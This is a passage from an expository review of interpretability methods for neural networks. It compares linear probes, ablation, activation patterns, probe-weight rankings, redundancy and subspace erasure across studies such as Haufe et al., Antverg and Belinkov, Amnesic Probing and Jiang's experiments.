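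These results may not carry over to convolutional networks. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, replacing a unit's activations with their means did more damage than setting them to zero. They used a separate mean for each position in a feature map. One possible reason is that many units in these networks are off for most images, so zero is an ordinary value for them and the mean is an unusual one. This explanation would not apply to a unit like A, which is never close to zero. Units like A are most likely to be in the most active cell of the grid.

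The effect of zeroing a unit also depends on the weights the next layer applies to its activation. In the example all three weights have the same size, but if A's weight were a tenth as large, zeroing A would disturb the next layer a tenth as much. A high magnitude therefore makes a large disturbance more likely but does not guarantee one.

Some results in the grid count against the magnitude explanation. If large activations were all that mattered, removing the most active cells in the less selective strips should also do serious damage. It did in MobileNetV2, but not in AlexNet or VGG16. This is not decisive, because a unit that raises all class scores by similar amounts can be removed without changing their ranks, however active it is.

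Repeating the experiment with other replacement values would help show whether the choice of zero is the main cause of the pattern. If the damage stayed in the most selective and most active cell under mean ablation, zero could not be the main cause. If the damage spread to the quieter selective cells, or to the cells selective against the class, then more of the units that probes highlight would turn out to matter, and the overlap would be larger than Hayne and colleagues reported. Because mean ablation has its own problems in convolutional networks, a careful version would also copy in activations from other images.

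### Why overlap cannot explain a probe's accuracy

No unit belongs to two cells of the same grid, and each cell has its own probe, which receives only that cell's activations. If a probe is accurate on a cell that can be removed without harming the network, its accuracy cannot come from important units in other cells.

Hayne and colleagues report cells of this kind, writing that removing the units with high probe accuracy had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. Taken literally, this conflicts with their finding that removing one of the most selective cells did the most damage, so they presumably mean the other high-accuracy cells, especially those selective against the class. Units B and C show why removing some of these cells may do more harm than it appears to. Hayne and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured effects only at the network's output, not in the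 intermediate layers.

The conclusion does not depend on these cells, however, because later layers do not affect a probe's accuracy. If someone replaced every layer after the probed one with random weights, the network could no longer name a bookcase, and none of its units would be important for doing so. Every probe on the earlier layer would be exactly as accurate as before.

The untrained digit network that Alain and Bengio probed is a real example of this. It could not yet do the task, so the accuracy of their probes could not come from units that the network needed for the task.

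Training can still make accuracy and importance rise together, because it tends to strengthen signals that help the network separate the classes. The units that probes highlight would then overlap with the units the network needs. But training would have produced both the overlap and the accuracy, so the overlap would not be the reason for the accuracy.

### How to test whether overlap makes probes informative

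Hayne and colleagues' proposal could also mean that probes are accurate for other reasons but help us understand the network's behaviour only when they draw on units that the network uses. The disjoint cells do not rule this out, but Hayne and colleagues did not test it. They measured how accurately probes predict the class and how much damage ablation does, but not how much anyone learns about the network from a probe.

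A test needs to measure what the probe reveals about the network, and one way is to check whether the probe repeats the network's mistakes. If the network classifies a particular junco as a robin, and a probe trained on the correct labels does too, the probe reflects something about how the network reaches its answers. There is no particular reason to expect the same mistake from a probe that only reads the correct class from the activations.

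The test could run as follows:

1. Ablate units or small groups of units in one layer and list those that matter most, using more than one replacement value. Measure the damage on all classes and not only on the target.
2. Fit one probe to the whole layer and a second probe to the layer without the important units.
3. Fit a third probe to the layer without an equal number of other units, chosen to match the important ones in selectivity and magnitude.
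4. Compare the three probes on new images that the network gets wrong, and count how often each probe gives the network's wrong answer.

The third probe is the control. Excluding any selective units might make a probe worse, so the drop in performance from excluding the important ones has to be larger than the drop from excluding similar but less important units.

Suppose the full probe matched 60 percent of the network's mistakes, the control matched 58 percent and the probe without the important units matched 35 percent. That would be good evidence for the overlap explanation, especially if the three probes were about equally accurate on the true classes. If the probe without the important units matched 57 percent instead, that would be evidence against the explanation, because removing the overlap would barely change how much the probe reveals about the network.

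The second result would still allow one defense of the overlap explanation. The remaining units might hold copies of the same information, so the refitted probe could still read the signal that the network uses from different units. Donnelly and Roegiest's probes recovered in this way after they removed the sentiment neuron. A defender could then say that the overlap is in the information rather than the units, but that would differ from the claim Hayne and colleagues made.

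The existing grids also allow an easier check. Hayne and colleagues used 50 classes and seven layers for AlexNet, which gives 350 pairs of grids. For each pair, one could compute the correlation between probe accuracy and rank deficit over the 16 cells. This would replace the visual comparison with a number and show whether the link is stronger for some classes than for others. It would measure how far probes and ablation agree, but not whether that agreement makes a probe more informative.

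### The 2024 study of similarity measures

Researchers often use similarity measures to summarize in one number how similarly two networks or two layers represent a set of images. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) later asked the same question about these measures, namely whether they respond to the information a network uses or only to the information that is present.

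They tested three families of measures:

- Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains.
- CKA (centred kernel alignment) checks whether pairs of images that are similar in one representation are also similar in the other.
- CCA (canonical correlation analysis) looks for directions in the two representations whose values rise and fall together.

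Hayne, Jung and Carter ablated groups of units and recorded the resulting changes in the network's performance and in how well a linear probe could decode the images. They then checked how closely each similarity measure tracked these two changes. Every measure they tested was more sensitive to decodability than to performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than the measures based on CCA, but their advantage was smaller for performance.

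The study records both decodability and performance after the same ablations, so it bears on the overlap explanation. If the units that make a class decodable were also the ones the network needs, the two effects would tend to move together, and a measure that tracked one would track the other about as well. The gap between them is further evidence that the overlap is only partial. It also supports the finding more firmly than the grids alone, since it does not depend on comparing heat maps by eye. The study still relies on ablation to measure what the network uses, so the choice of replacement value could matter here too.

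Earlier experiments had already found cases in which similarity did not track performance. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a study by Ding and colleagues that removed principal components, the directions that summarise how activations vary across inputs. CKA similarity remained high even after the model's accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. *ReSi* (2024), a set of six tests for similarity measures, notes that earlier comparisons, including the one by Hayne, Jung and Carter, covered only a few of the most popular measures. Hayne, Jung and Carter's result may therefore not hold for all similarity measures.

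The right standard for judging such measures is open to debate. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes that differences in measured similarity should correspond to differences in behaviour. Comparing performance before and after an ablation applies this standard within a single network.

Instead of removing units, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues changed the training in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained networks on handwritten digits and added a second training objective that changed how the units were organised into functional groups. CKA, Procrustes and a related measure called RSA showed no statistically significant difference between networks trained with and without this objective, but the networks' patterns of attribution, which indicate how much each part contributes to the output, differed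 significantly. Two networks can therefore score as similar on measures based on decodable information even though their units are organised differently.

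## What a large probe weight says about a unit

Hayne and colleagues judged a group of units by how well a probe could read the class from it. Many other researchers fit one probe to a whole layer and take a large weight on a unit as a sign that the unit carries the property, and sometimes that the network relies on the unit. Neither conclusion follows from the weight alone. As unit 2 of the toy layer showed, a unit can have a large weight even if it responds equally to every class, so the puzzle's first claim, that probes highlight selective units, may not hold for units picked by weight.

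### Weights that cancel noise

Suppose two units have these activations:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Here s is the signal that the probe should recover, and n is noise, meaning anything else that makes the activations vary. A probe with weights w = (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Its weight on x₂ is as large in magnitude as its weight on x₁, although x₂ contains no signal. In units 1 and 2 of the toy layer, s is 1 for birds and 0 for other objects, and n is the contribution of brightness.

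The example comes from research on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe two measurement channels, such as electrodes, that both pick up a disturbance like the heartbeat, while only one also picks up the signal. They point out that nonzero weights on both channels show only that at least one of them contains the signal. The sign of a weight can also mislead. The weight on x₂, the channel without the signal, is negative, but x₂ is no lower when the signal is present.

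A channel with no signal can even have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages 0 in both. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. But the noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions, so adding channel 2 cancels some of the noise in channel 1. Channel 2 also fluctuates less, so the probe has to double it to cancel as much noise as possible. The best weight for channel 2 is therefore twice the weight for channel 1, and the weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition.

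### Converting weights into a pattern

To find out where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern. If x is the list of activations and ŝ is the probe's output, the pattern is

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

The covariance, Cov, measures how much each unit's activation rises and falls with the probe's output. The variance, Var, measures how much the output varies. Each entry of a is the average change in a unit's activation when the probe's output rises by 1.

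In the two-unit example ŝ equals s. If the signal and the noise are uncorrelated, the entries are:

- for x₁, Cov(s + n, s) / Var(s) = Var(s) / Var(s) = 1
- for x₂, Cov(n, s) / Var(s) = 0

The pattern is a = (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x₁ alone. In the example with weights in the ratio 1 to 2, the same conversion also correctly gives channel 2 an entry of zero.

In the toy layer, the probe's output is unit 1 minus unit 2, which is 1 for birds and 0 for other objects. The pattern over the three units is then (1, 0, 2), so unit 3 has the largest entry even though its probe weight is zero. Each entry equals the unit's average on birds minus its average on other objects.

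A result from Haufe and colleagues explains the match. For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, replacing the probe's output with the true label gives the same pattern, up to scale. With two classes, this amounts to comparing each unit's average activation in one class with its average in the other. The correction therefore turns probe weights into a measure of selectivity, which a researcher could have computed without a probe. Corrected probes do highlight selective units, but only because "highlight" now refers to a unit's selectivity instead of its weight in the probe.

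According to Haufe and colleagues, researchers can interpret the weights directly only if the channels are uncorrelated, which is hardly ever true of real brain recordings. Units in the same layer of a network are also likely to be correlated, because they usually compute their activations from the same inputs. Even uncorrelated units could rank differently by weight and by pattern, because the pattern multiplies each weight by the variance of its unit.

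A pattern also depends on the images the researcher uses. Suppose three-quarters of the bird photographs are bright, but only a quarter of the others are. The brightness term n, which is 2 in bright light and 0 in dim light, averages 1.5 for birds and 0.5 for everything else. The pattern for units 1 and 2 changes from (1, 0) to (2, 1), although the network and the probe weights stay the same. Unit 2 now helps to predict birds, but only because bird photographs in this set are more often bright.

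Brain researchers still use the correction. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals* (Karapanagiotidis, Morland and colleagues, 2026) used linear classifiers to predict from magnetic brain recordings whether people saw squares move horizontally or vertically. The study compared the contributions of brain regions using patterns instead of raw weights. A motion-sensitive region called hMT+ contributed relatively more when the motion was illusory than when it was real.

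### How the fitting method changes the weights

Two equally accurate probes can rank the units of a layer differently, partly because a weight depends on the scale of its unit's activations. If those activations were all ten times smaller, the probe would need a weight ten times larger to make the same use of the unit. In the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) note that the variance of units differs strikingly between layers. They recommend rescaling all units to the same mean and spread before fitting the probe, though rescaling can create its own artefact.

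Another reason is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that researchers add to the probe's training. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. Suppose unit A's activation is s and unit B's is 0.9s, making B a slightly weaker copy of A. Many pairs of weights recover s exactly, so probes that use them give the same answers. Among these pairs, the L1 penalty is smallest for (1, 0), which leaves B out, while the L2 penalty is smallest for about (0.55, 0.50), which makes B look almost as important as A.

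According to Sajjad et al., Radford et al. used an L1 penalty, which concentrates the weight on a few specialised units, while Lakretz et al. used L2, which spreads it over groups of units. A finding that a property is "localised" in a few units may therefore be partly due to the penalty.

With more than two labels, the researcher also has to merge each label's row of weights into one ranking. The original method for ranking language-model units by weight took equally many units from each label, so a label with only two important units would contribute as many to the top of the list as a label with ten. To avoid this, Antverg and Belinkov averaged the absolute weights over all labels.

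### Why causal importance needs a separate test

The weights w describe how a probe can recover a property, and the pattern a describes where the property shows up. Whether the network uses a unit depends on what the later layers do with it. Return to x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, and consider three networks that are identical up to this layer:

| What the later layers compute | Effect of ablating x₁ | Effect of ablating x₂ | Vector that matches |
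| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | Output changes | None | a = (1, 0) |
| x₁ − x₂ | Output changes | Output changes | w = (1, −1) |
| x₂ | None | Output changes | Neither |

The three networks have the same activations at this layer, so they also have the same w and a, and no calculation on those activations can tell them apart. If the later layers read only x₁, removing x₂ is harmless and the pattern is the better guide. If they compute x₁ − x₂, as the probe does, removing x₂ puts the noise back into the output, so the pattern's zero is misleading and the weight is the better guide. The third network could have a task that depends on brightness and not on birds.

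This limit is easy to miss because the correction was designed for measuring instruments. An electrode records the brain's activity, and unplugging it doesn't change that activity. But a unit in a network passes its activation on to the next layer, so even a unit that carries only noise can be essential to a computation that subtracts the noise. Haufe and colleagues motivate their paper partly with the example of a surgeon deciding where to cut. Someone who relied on the pattern to make a similar decision in the second network would remove x₂ and damage the function they wanted to preserve.

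*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (Conan, 2025) applies Belinkov's caution about probes to networks that help estimate the effects of medical treatments. For example, a probe might find a patient's age in a network that relies only on blood pressure, because the two tend to rise together.

### Three rankings of the same units

The most detailed comparison of weights with other ways of choosing units is Antverg and Belinkov's study of multilingual BERT. Each of its three rankings has a different weakness:

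- The linear ranking, by probe weight, can include units that only cancel noise.
- The Gaussian ranking adds one unit at a time, using a probe that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations for each label. It can miss pairs of units that are informative only together, and units whose activations don't follow a bell curve.
- The probe-free ranking, by difference in averages, gives the same order as the pattern of a least-squares probe when there are two labels. It ignores units like x₂, whose averages are equal.

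Researchers usually test a ranking of units by giving the top units to the probe that produced the ranking and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. For example, the test would favour a poor ranking if its probe reached 90 percent accuracy with a poor choice of 50 units while another probe reached only 80 percent with the best 50.

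To separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking, they gave every ranking to both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They also tested a random ranking and reversed versions of the others, which put the supposedly least relevant units first. In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, the probes did best with the original rankings and worst with the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian probe, once it had enough units, did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own top units. In other cases the Gaussian probe fitted the data so badly that the linear probe did better even with random or reversed rankings.

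Memorisation explains part of the Gaussian probe's success. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word an arbitrary label and tested how well the probes learned these labels. Beyond a certain number of units, the linear probe always had a larger gap than the Gaussian probe between accuracy on the real attribute and accuracy on the arbitrary labels. The Gaussian probe was therefore relying more on memorising each word's label. Memorisation helps most with parts of speech, where many examples are frequently repeated function words.

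With the probe held fixed, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of units and the linear ranking for larger ones. Even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it had only a few units. The probe-free ranking usually came third. Judged by decodability, probe weights are a reasonable way to choose a large set of units, but the Gaussian ranking is better for choosing a small one.

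### What happened when the units were changed

Ablation barely distinguished the rankings. With every ranking, zeroing enough units to cause errors made the model produce mostly punctuation or common words such as "and", instead of the right word in the wrong form. In some cases, removing units from the bottom of a ranking had more of the intended effect than removing them from the top. So units with large probe weights were no more clearly needed than units with small ones. However, the model's task was easy, because Antverg and Belinkov did not hide the words it had to predict. A model that only has to reproduce a word in its input may tolerate more damage than one that has to guess a missing word.

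Pushing the units towards the averages for a different label separated the rankings more clearly. For unit i, the new activation was

hᵢ' = hᵢ + αᵢ (target averageᵢ − current averageᵢ)

The multiplier αᵢ was 8 for the highest-ranked unit and fell to 0 for the lowest. A push succeeded if the model produced the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table gives some of the success rates at the point where pushing more units stopped helping much, with the number of units in brackets:

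| Attribute and layer | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probe-free ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |

The probe-free ranking had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 combinations of attribute, language and layer in this test, and the linear ranking had the highest in the other 5. The Gaussian ranking never came first, although it did well in the probing tests. The result was closer in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where the probe-free ranking led in 11 combinations and the linear ranking in 8, with 5 ties. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the units that encode an attribute overlap with the units the model uses, but are not the same.

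However, the test favours the probe-free ranking. It moves each unit by a multiple of the difference between its averages, and the probe-free ranking gives the largest multipliers to the units with the largest differences. A unit like x₂ has no difference between its averages, so the test never moves it, however large its probe weight and however much the model depends on it. The probe-free ranking also produced the largest disturbance overall, which may help explain why it caused more unrelated errors.

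The same problem weakens one of the controls used to test whether the rankings had found the right units. Pushing units in reversed order did not affect the model's output, but for the probe-free ranking this was almost guaranteed, because the lowest-ranked units have nearly equal averages and hardly move. The random rankings are a better control. They sometimes raised the error rate a little, but all the proper rankings did better.

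### Removing high-weight units from a translation model

Ranking units by probe weight had looked more successful in an earlier study. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks to translate between languages and fitted linear probes for properties such as part of speech. To check the rankings, they kept the top 10 percent of units, set the rest to zero, and ran the probe again without retraining it. In one English model, accuracy on part of speech fell from 93.5 percent to 69.8 percent. When they kept only the bottom 10 percent of units, it fell to 15.8 percent.

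Most of this gap comes from how the probe works and is weak evidence about the units. A probe computes its score from its weights, so removing the units with large weights lowers its accuracy more. When Dalvi and colleagues trained new probes on selected units, the 10 percent with the largest weights gave 89.1 percent accuracy and the 10 percent with the smallest gave 80.6 percent, so even the units with the smallest weights held most of the information.

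Dalvi and colleagues also devised a ranking that needs neither a probe nor labels. They trained three translation models on different data and scored each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another model. The idea is that if separately trained networks learn the same unit, the task probably requires it. Removing the top 50 units in this ranking, 2.5 percent of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5 points. Removing the top units ranked by variance, or by how far their values lay from the mean, did less damage, and less than 10 percent of the top 50 in either ranking were also in the cross-model top 50.

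Some of the damage may come from using zero as the replacement value. Several of the top units track a word's position in the sentence. One is strongly negative at the beginning, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Setting it to zero removes the position information and also gives later layers the value for a mid-sentence word, wherever the word actually is. Li and Janson call this effect spoofing, and it could make position units look more important than they are.

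Dalvi and colleagues tested probe weights most directly by removing units from the English-French translation model in the order the probes ranked them. This reduced translation quality more than removing units from the bottom of the cross-model ranking, but less than removing units from the top. Removing the units identified by the probes for word meaning did slightly more damage than removing those identified by the probes for part of speech. Some units ranked high by both methods, including the position units, which a probe for word position had also picked out.

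In this case, removing units with large probe weights did change what a network does, which fits the idea of a partial overlap. The result is weaker evidence that the weights themselves find important units, because the comparison was with the bottom of the cross-model ranking, the units that Dalvi and colleagues expected to matter least. Removing random units would probably also do more damage than removing those. Random units from the same layers would have been a fairer comparison.

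## Redundancy: why removing one unit or direction can show nothing

Ablating a unit or direction may do no damage either because the network does not use it or because other copies of the same information make up for the loss. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the unit or direction is irrelevant.

### A decision shared by 50 units

Suppose that 50 units each output 1 for a bird and 0 for anything else, and the next layer outputs "bird" when their average is above 0.5. Setting one unit to zero lowers the average on birds from 1 to 0.98, which doesn't change any of the network's outputs. This is true of each of the 50 units, so single-unit ablation would suggest that none of them matters. Setting 24 units to zero leaves an average of 0.52, but setting one more to zero lowers it to 0.5, and the network then misses every bird.

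The effects of single ablations therefore don't add up to the effect of removing the whole group. A finer measure than accuracy would detect the fall from 1 to 0.98, but that fall is only a fiftieth of the full effect.

The network may benefit from using all the units in this example. If each one also carries independent noise, averaging 50 of them makes the noise about seven times smaller. Removing one then increases the remaining noise by about 1 percent.

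The network can do without any one of the 50 units, but not without the direction that weights them all equally. That direction contains the whole signal, so ablating it sets every unit to zero on birds.

### Two copies of the same value

Removing a direction can also leave the information in place if the layer holds another copy of it. Jiang gives an example in which a layer holds the same value twice, so that h = (y, y). Suppose y is 1 for birds and 0 for other objects, and the probe reads y from the first unit. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe can read y from the second unit without error.

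The effect on the network depends on what the later layers read:

| What the later layers read | First unit set to 0 on a bird | First unit set to 1 on another object | Both units set to 0 on a bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first unit | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| The second unit | No change | No change | Answer changes |
| The larger of the two | No change | Answer changes | Answer changes |

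Suppose two units are each 1 on images of birds and 0 on other images. If the later layers use only the second unit, the first is irrelevant. If they use the larger of the two values, the first is redundant. Setting the first unit to 0 on a bird image has no effect in either case, so this ablation doesn't distinguish irrelevance from redundancy. Copying the first unit's value from a bird image into an image without a bird does distinguish them, because it changes the network's answer only if the later layers use that unit.

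A unit or group of units is necessary if the network cannot do the task without it, and sufficient if changing it alone changes the answer. Ablation tests whether units are necessary, and activation patching tests whether they are sufficient. When the later layers take the larger of two units' values, either unit is sufficient to produce the answer "bird", but neither is necessary. In the averaging example, a single unit is neither necessary nor sufficient, since changing it moves the average by only 0.02.

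### Erasing a property from a layer

Testing whether a network needs y means removing every copy of it. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection, which it used to remove protected attributes such as gender from representations of text:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Project out the direction that the probe uses, keeping only what lies at right angles to it (the probe's nullspace).
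3. Fit a new probe to what remains.
4. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance.

One round is usually not enough because several directions can each capture part of the property. The directions collected over all the rounds span a subspace, and removing them all is called subspace erasure.

In the two-copy example, the first round removes one unit and the second removes the other. A single projection would also work if it removed the direction (1, 1) instead, because that turns (y, y) into (0, 0). This direction is the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues would compute for the probe, since both units rise with y.

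*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes a method of this kind, Mean Projection, which removes the direction between the average activations of two groups. In experiments on gender, one projection blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less. So even when removing one direction would be enough, the probe's weights may give a different one.

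Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to find out which properties a running model needs. They erased grammatical properties from the final activations of the language model BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94 percent of the time, because in this version of the test it could see the words it had to predict:

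| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
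| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because erasing them removed nearly the whole layer and removing random directions was almost as harmful. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode (always guessing the more common label would be right only about 59 percent of the time), but erasing them did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasing the property harmed BERT.

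Erasure removes only the information that linear probes can detect. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still detect it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had presumably rebuilt it from information that linear probes could not detect.

### Refitting the probe after an ablation

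Although amnesic probing was available, removing a single probe direction remained common. Jiang tested whether that removes the information at all, using small networks trained on three tasks:

- **Parity:** say whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even.
- **S₃:** keep track of the order of three objects through a series of swaps and rotations. There are six possible orders.
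- **Dyck-2:** say how deeply nested the current position is in a string with two kinds of brackets, from 0 to 10.

Jiang trained five types of network: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). Each network had four layers with 128 units. Jiang trained four networks from different random seeds for each of the 15 combinations of task and type.

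In every case, the probe's target was also the answer the network had learned to give. Only a normalisation step and the output head come after the last layer, so that layer must contain the answer in some form. A valid test of necessity should therefore show that the network needs that information.

Single-direction ablation failed this test on Parity and S₃. Removing the probe's direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by 0 to 4.9 percent. This small drop does not show that the networks made little use of the answer, since they needed it to produce their output.

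Jiang then fitted new probes to the altered activations. For the transformer on Dyck-2, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the ablation. For Mamba on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. When there are more than two possible answers, a probe uses several directions, but a new probe could still recover the answer after Jiang removed all of them at once.

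The refit check also limits what large ablation effects can show. On Dyck-2, removing the probe's direction lowered the networks' accuracy by close to a third, yet a refitted probe did as well as before. The networks were sensitive to that direction, but the information was still in the layer, so the drop can't show what would happen without the information.

The paper reports inconsistent losses from single-direction ablation on Parity. An appendix gives 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer, well above the range in the main text. If the appendix is right, single-direction ablation missed less than the main text suggests, but the refit results still hold.

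### What it costs to erase the whole subspace

Jiang next applied subspace erasure to the first layer where the answer became readable, which on Parity and S₃ was nearly always the last. The measure was the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On Parity, where chance is 50 percent, a fall in accuracy from 100 to 55 percent is a relative loss of 45/50, or 0.9. As a control, Jiang removed random subspaces with the same number of directions.

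In nine of the ten combinations of network type with Parity or S₃, the relative loss was between 0.78 and 0.98. Random subspaces cost at most 0.04. These are some of the averages over four seeds:

| Task and network | Directions removed (of 128) | Accuracy of a refitted probe | Loss from erasure | Loss from a random subspace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% (chance 50%) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
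| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% (chance 16.7%) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| S₃, LSTM | 100 | 56.1% | 0.925 | 0.000 |

Mamba-2 provides the clearest evidence that the erased information was necessary, since after the erasure linear probes were almost at chance and the networks lost nearly all their performance. The LSTM results are less clear because Jiang stopped after erasing 100 directions, when a new probe could still read parity with 85.9 percent accuracy. The LSTMs therefore showed a large loss while the information was still readable, the same pattern that made the single-direction results on Dyck-2 uninformative.

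The random subspaces rule out the explanation that deleting so many directions would damage the network whatever they contained. But they are a lenient control. Erasure is meant to remove all of a signal, while removing 100 random directions out of 128 leaves, on average, about 22 percent of its squared length, which may be enough to tell odd from even.

On Dyck-2, which has 11 possible answers, removing 100 random directions was itself destructive, so Jiang compared the networks after removing 32. The transformer lost 0.83 from erasure and 0.04 from random removal, and the two Mamba types also showed a wide gap. The gap was smaller in the LSTM, which lost 0.57 from erasure and 0.28 from random removal.

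Mamba was the exception on Parity, with an average loss of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.40 across seeds. In one of its four networks, erasing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4 percent, yet the network still solved the task with no loss. Since this was the last layer, the answer must have survived there in a form that linear probes could not detect but the normalisation step and output head could use. Even a complete linear erasure can therefore leave behind information that the network uses.

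### Directions along which activations hardly vary

A single-direction ablation can also have no effect if the researcher rescaled all units to the same spread before fitting the probe. The researcher has to divide each of the probe's weights by its unit's original spread before ablating, or the ablation can remove the wrong direction from the running network.

Suppose unit A has a spread of 1 and unit B has a spread of 0.01. A probe on the rescaled activations gives them weights of 1 and 0.1, so it relies mostly on A. Converted back to the original scale, the weights are 1 and 10, so the direction points almost entirely along B. Ablating that direction by projecting it out leaves 99 percent of A's variation in place.

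Jiang found this problem in a pretrained Mamba model with 130 million parameters, fine-tuned on Parity. The model's activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, and ablating the direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 0.02 percent. Jiang treats a single-direction result as uninterpretable unless the activations carry at least three times as much energy along the probe's direction as along random ones.

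### Larger models and a test of sufficiency

In the same Mamba model, subspace erasure on Parity cost 0.89 of the above-chance accuracy. Pythia-160M, a pretrained transformer, lost 0.71. Removing random subspaces of 256 directions, the most that Jiang's erasures could remove, cost the two models 0.013 and 0.024. The contrast with 0.02 percent is large, but two things limit what it shows:

- Erasure was usually incomplete. These models have 768 units per layer, and only 4 of the 16 runs on Parity and Dyck-2 brought the probe down to chance within 256 directions. Jiang regards the losses as lower bounds for that reason.
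- The results varied widely between seeds. The standard deviation for Pythia on Parity was 0.35, about half the average loss.

Jiang also used activation patching on Mamba, pairing sequences that had different correct answers. Jiang copied the activations at one position in the second-to-last layer from the first sequence's run into the second's and measured how far the score for the first sequence's answer recovered. The copied activations restored 97.5 percent of the difference on Parity and 98.4 percent on Dyck-2.

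The activations at that position were therefore nearly sufficient for the answer, although removing a single direction from the layer had almost no effect on Parity. The patch replaced all 768 numbers, and only one more layer and the output head came after it. It confirms that the activations contained the answer but doesn't show which directions held it, or how readability and use compare at earlier layers.

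### From single units to shared directions

Jiang's results concern information spread over several directions. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found redundancy among single units in a language model with 125 million parameters. The model was not a standard transformer, and some of its units computed explicit logical combinations, such as "A and not B", which made a few of them easy to interpret. One unit distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words.

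Ablating that unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats, a change of about 0.1 percent in the probability of the correct next word. Oskin then removed the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output, which removes the contribution of every unit that writes to that direction. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length, and more of the increase came at function words. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

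Oskin concludes that the unit is redundant, not irrelevant. The large ratio is good evidence that the model uses the distinction, but weaker evidence about the unit. The unit could track the distinction without later layers relying on it. The ratio also doesn't show how large the damage was, because removing a random direction from a wide layer usually has very little effect.

Oskin matched the random directions for length but not for how much the activations vary along them. Jiang did match for variance, and removing the matched random directions reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.004. So variance alone probably doesn't explain the damage from removing a probe's direction in Jiang's networks, though Oskin's model could differ.

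Removing blocks of logic units one at a time can also understate their joint effect. In Oskin's model, removing a single whole block usually did little damage, and the separate effects added up to about 3.5 nats. Removing all the blocks together did 5.16 nats of damage. However, removing an equal number of ordinary units at random did 4.63 nats of damage, so much of the joint effect was not specific to the logic units.

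Ablating a direction removes copies spread across units, as in the 50-unit example, but leaves copies in other directions, as in the two-copy example. Oskin did not refit a probe after the removal, so the model may still have held other copies. If it did, even the ratio of 148 would understate how much the model depends on the distinction.

### When erasure removes too much or too little

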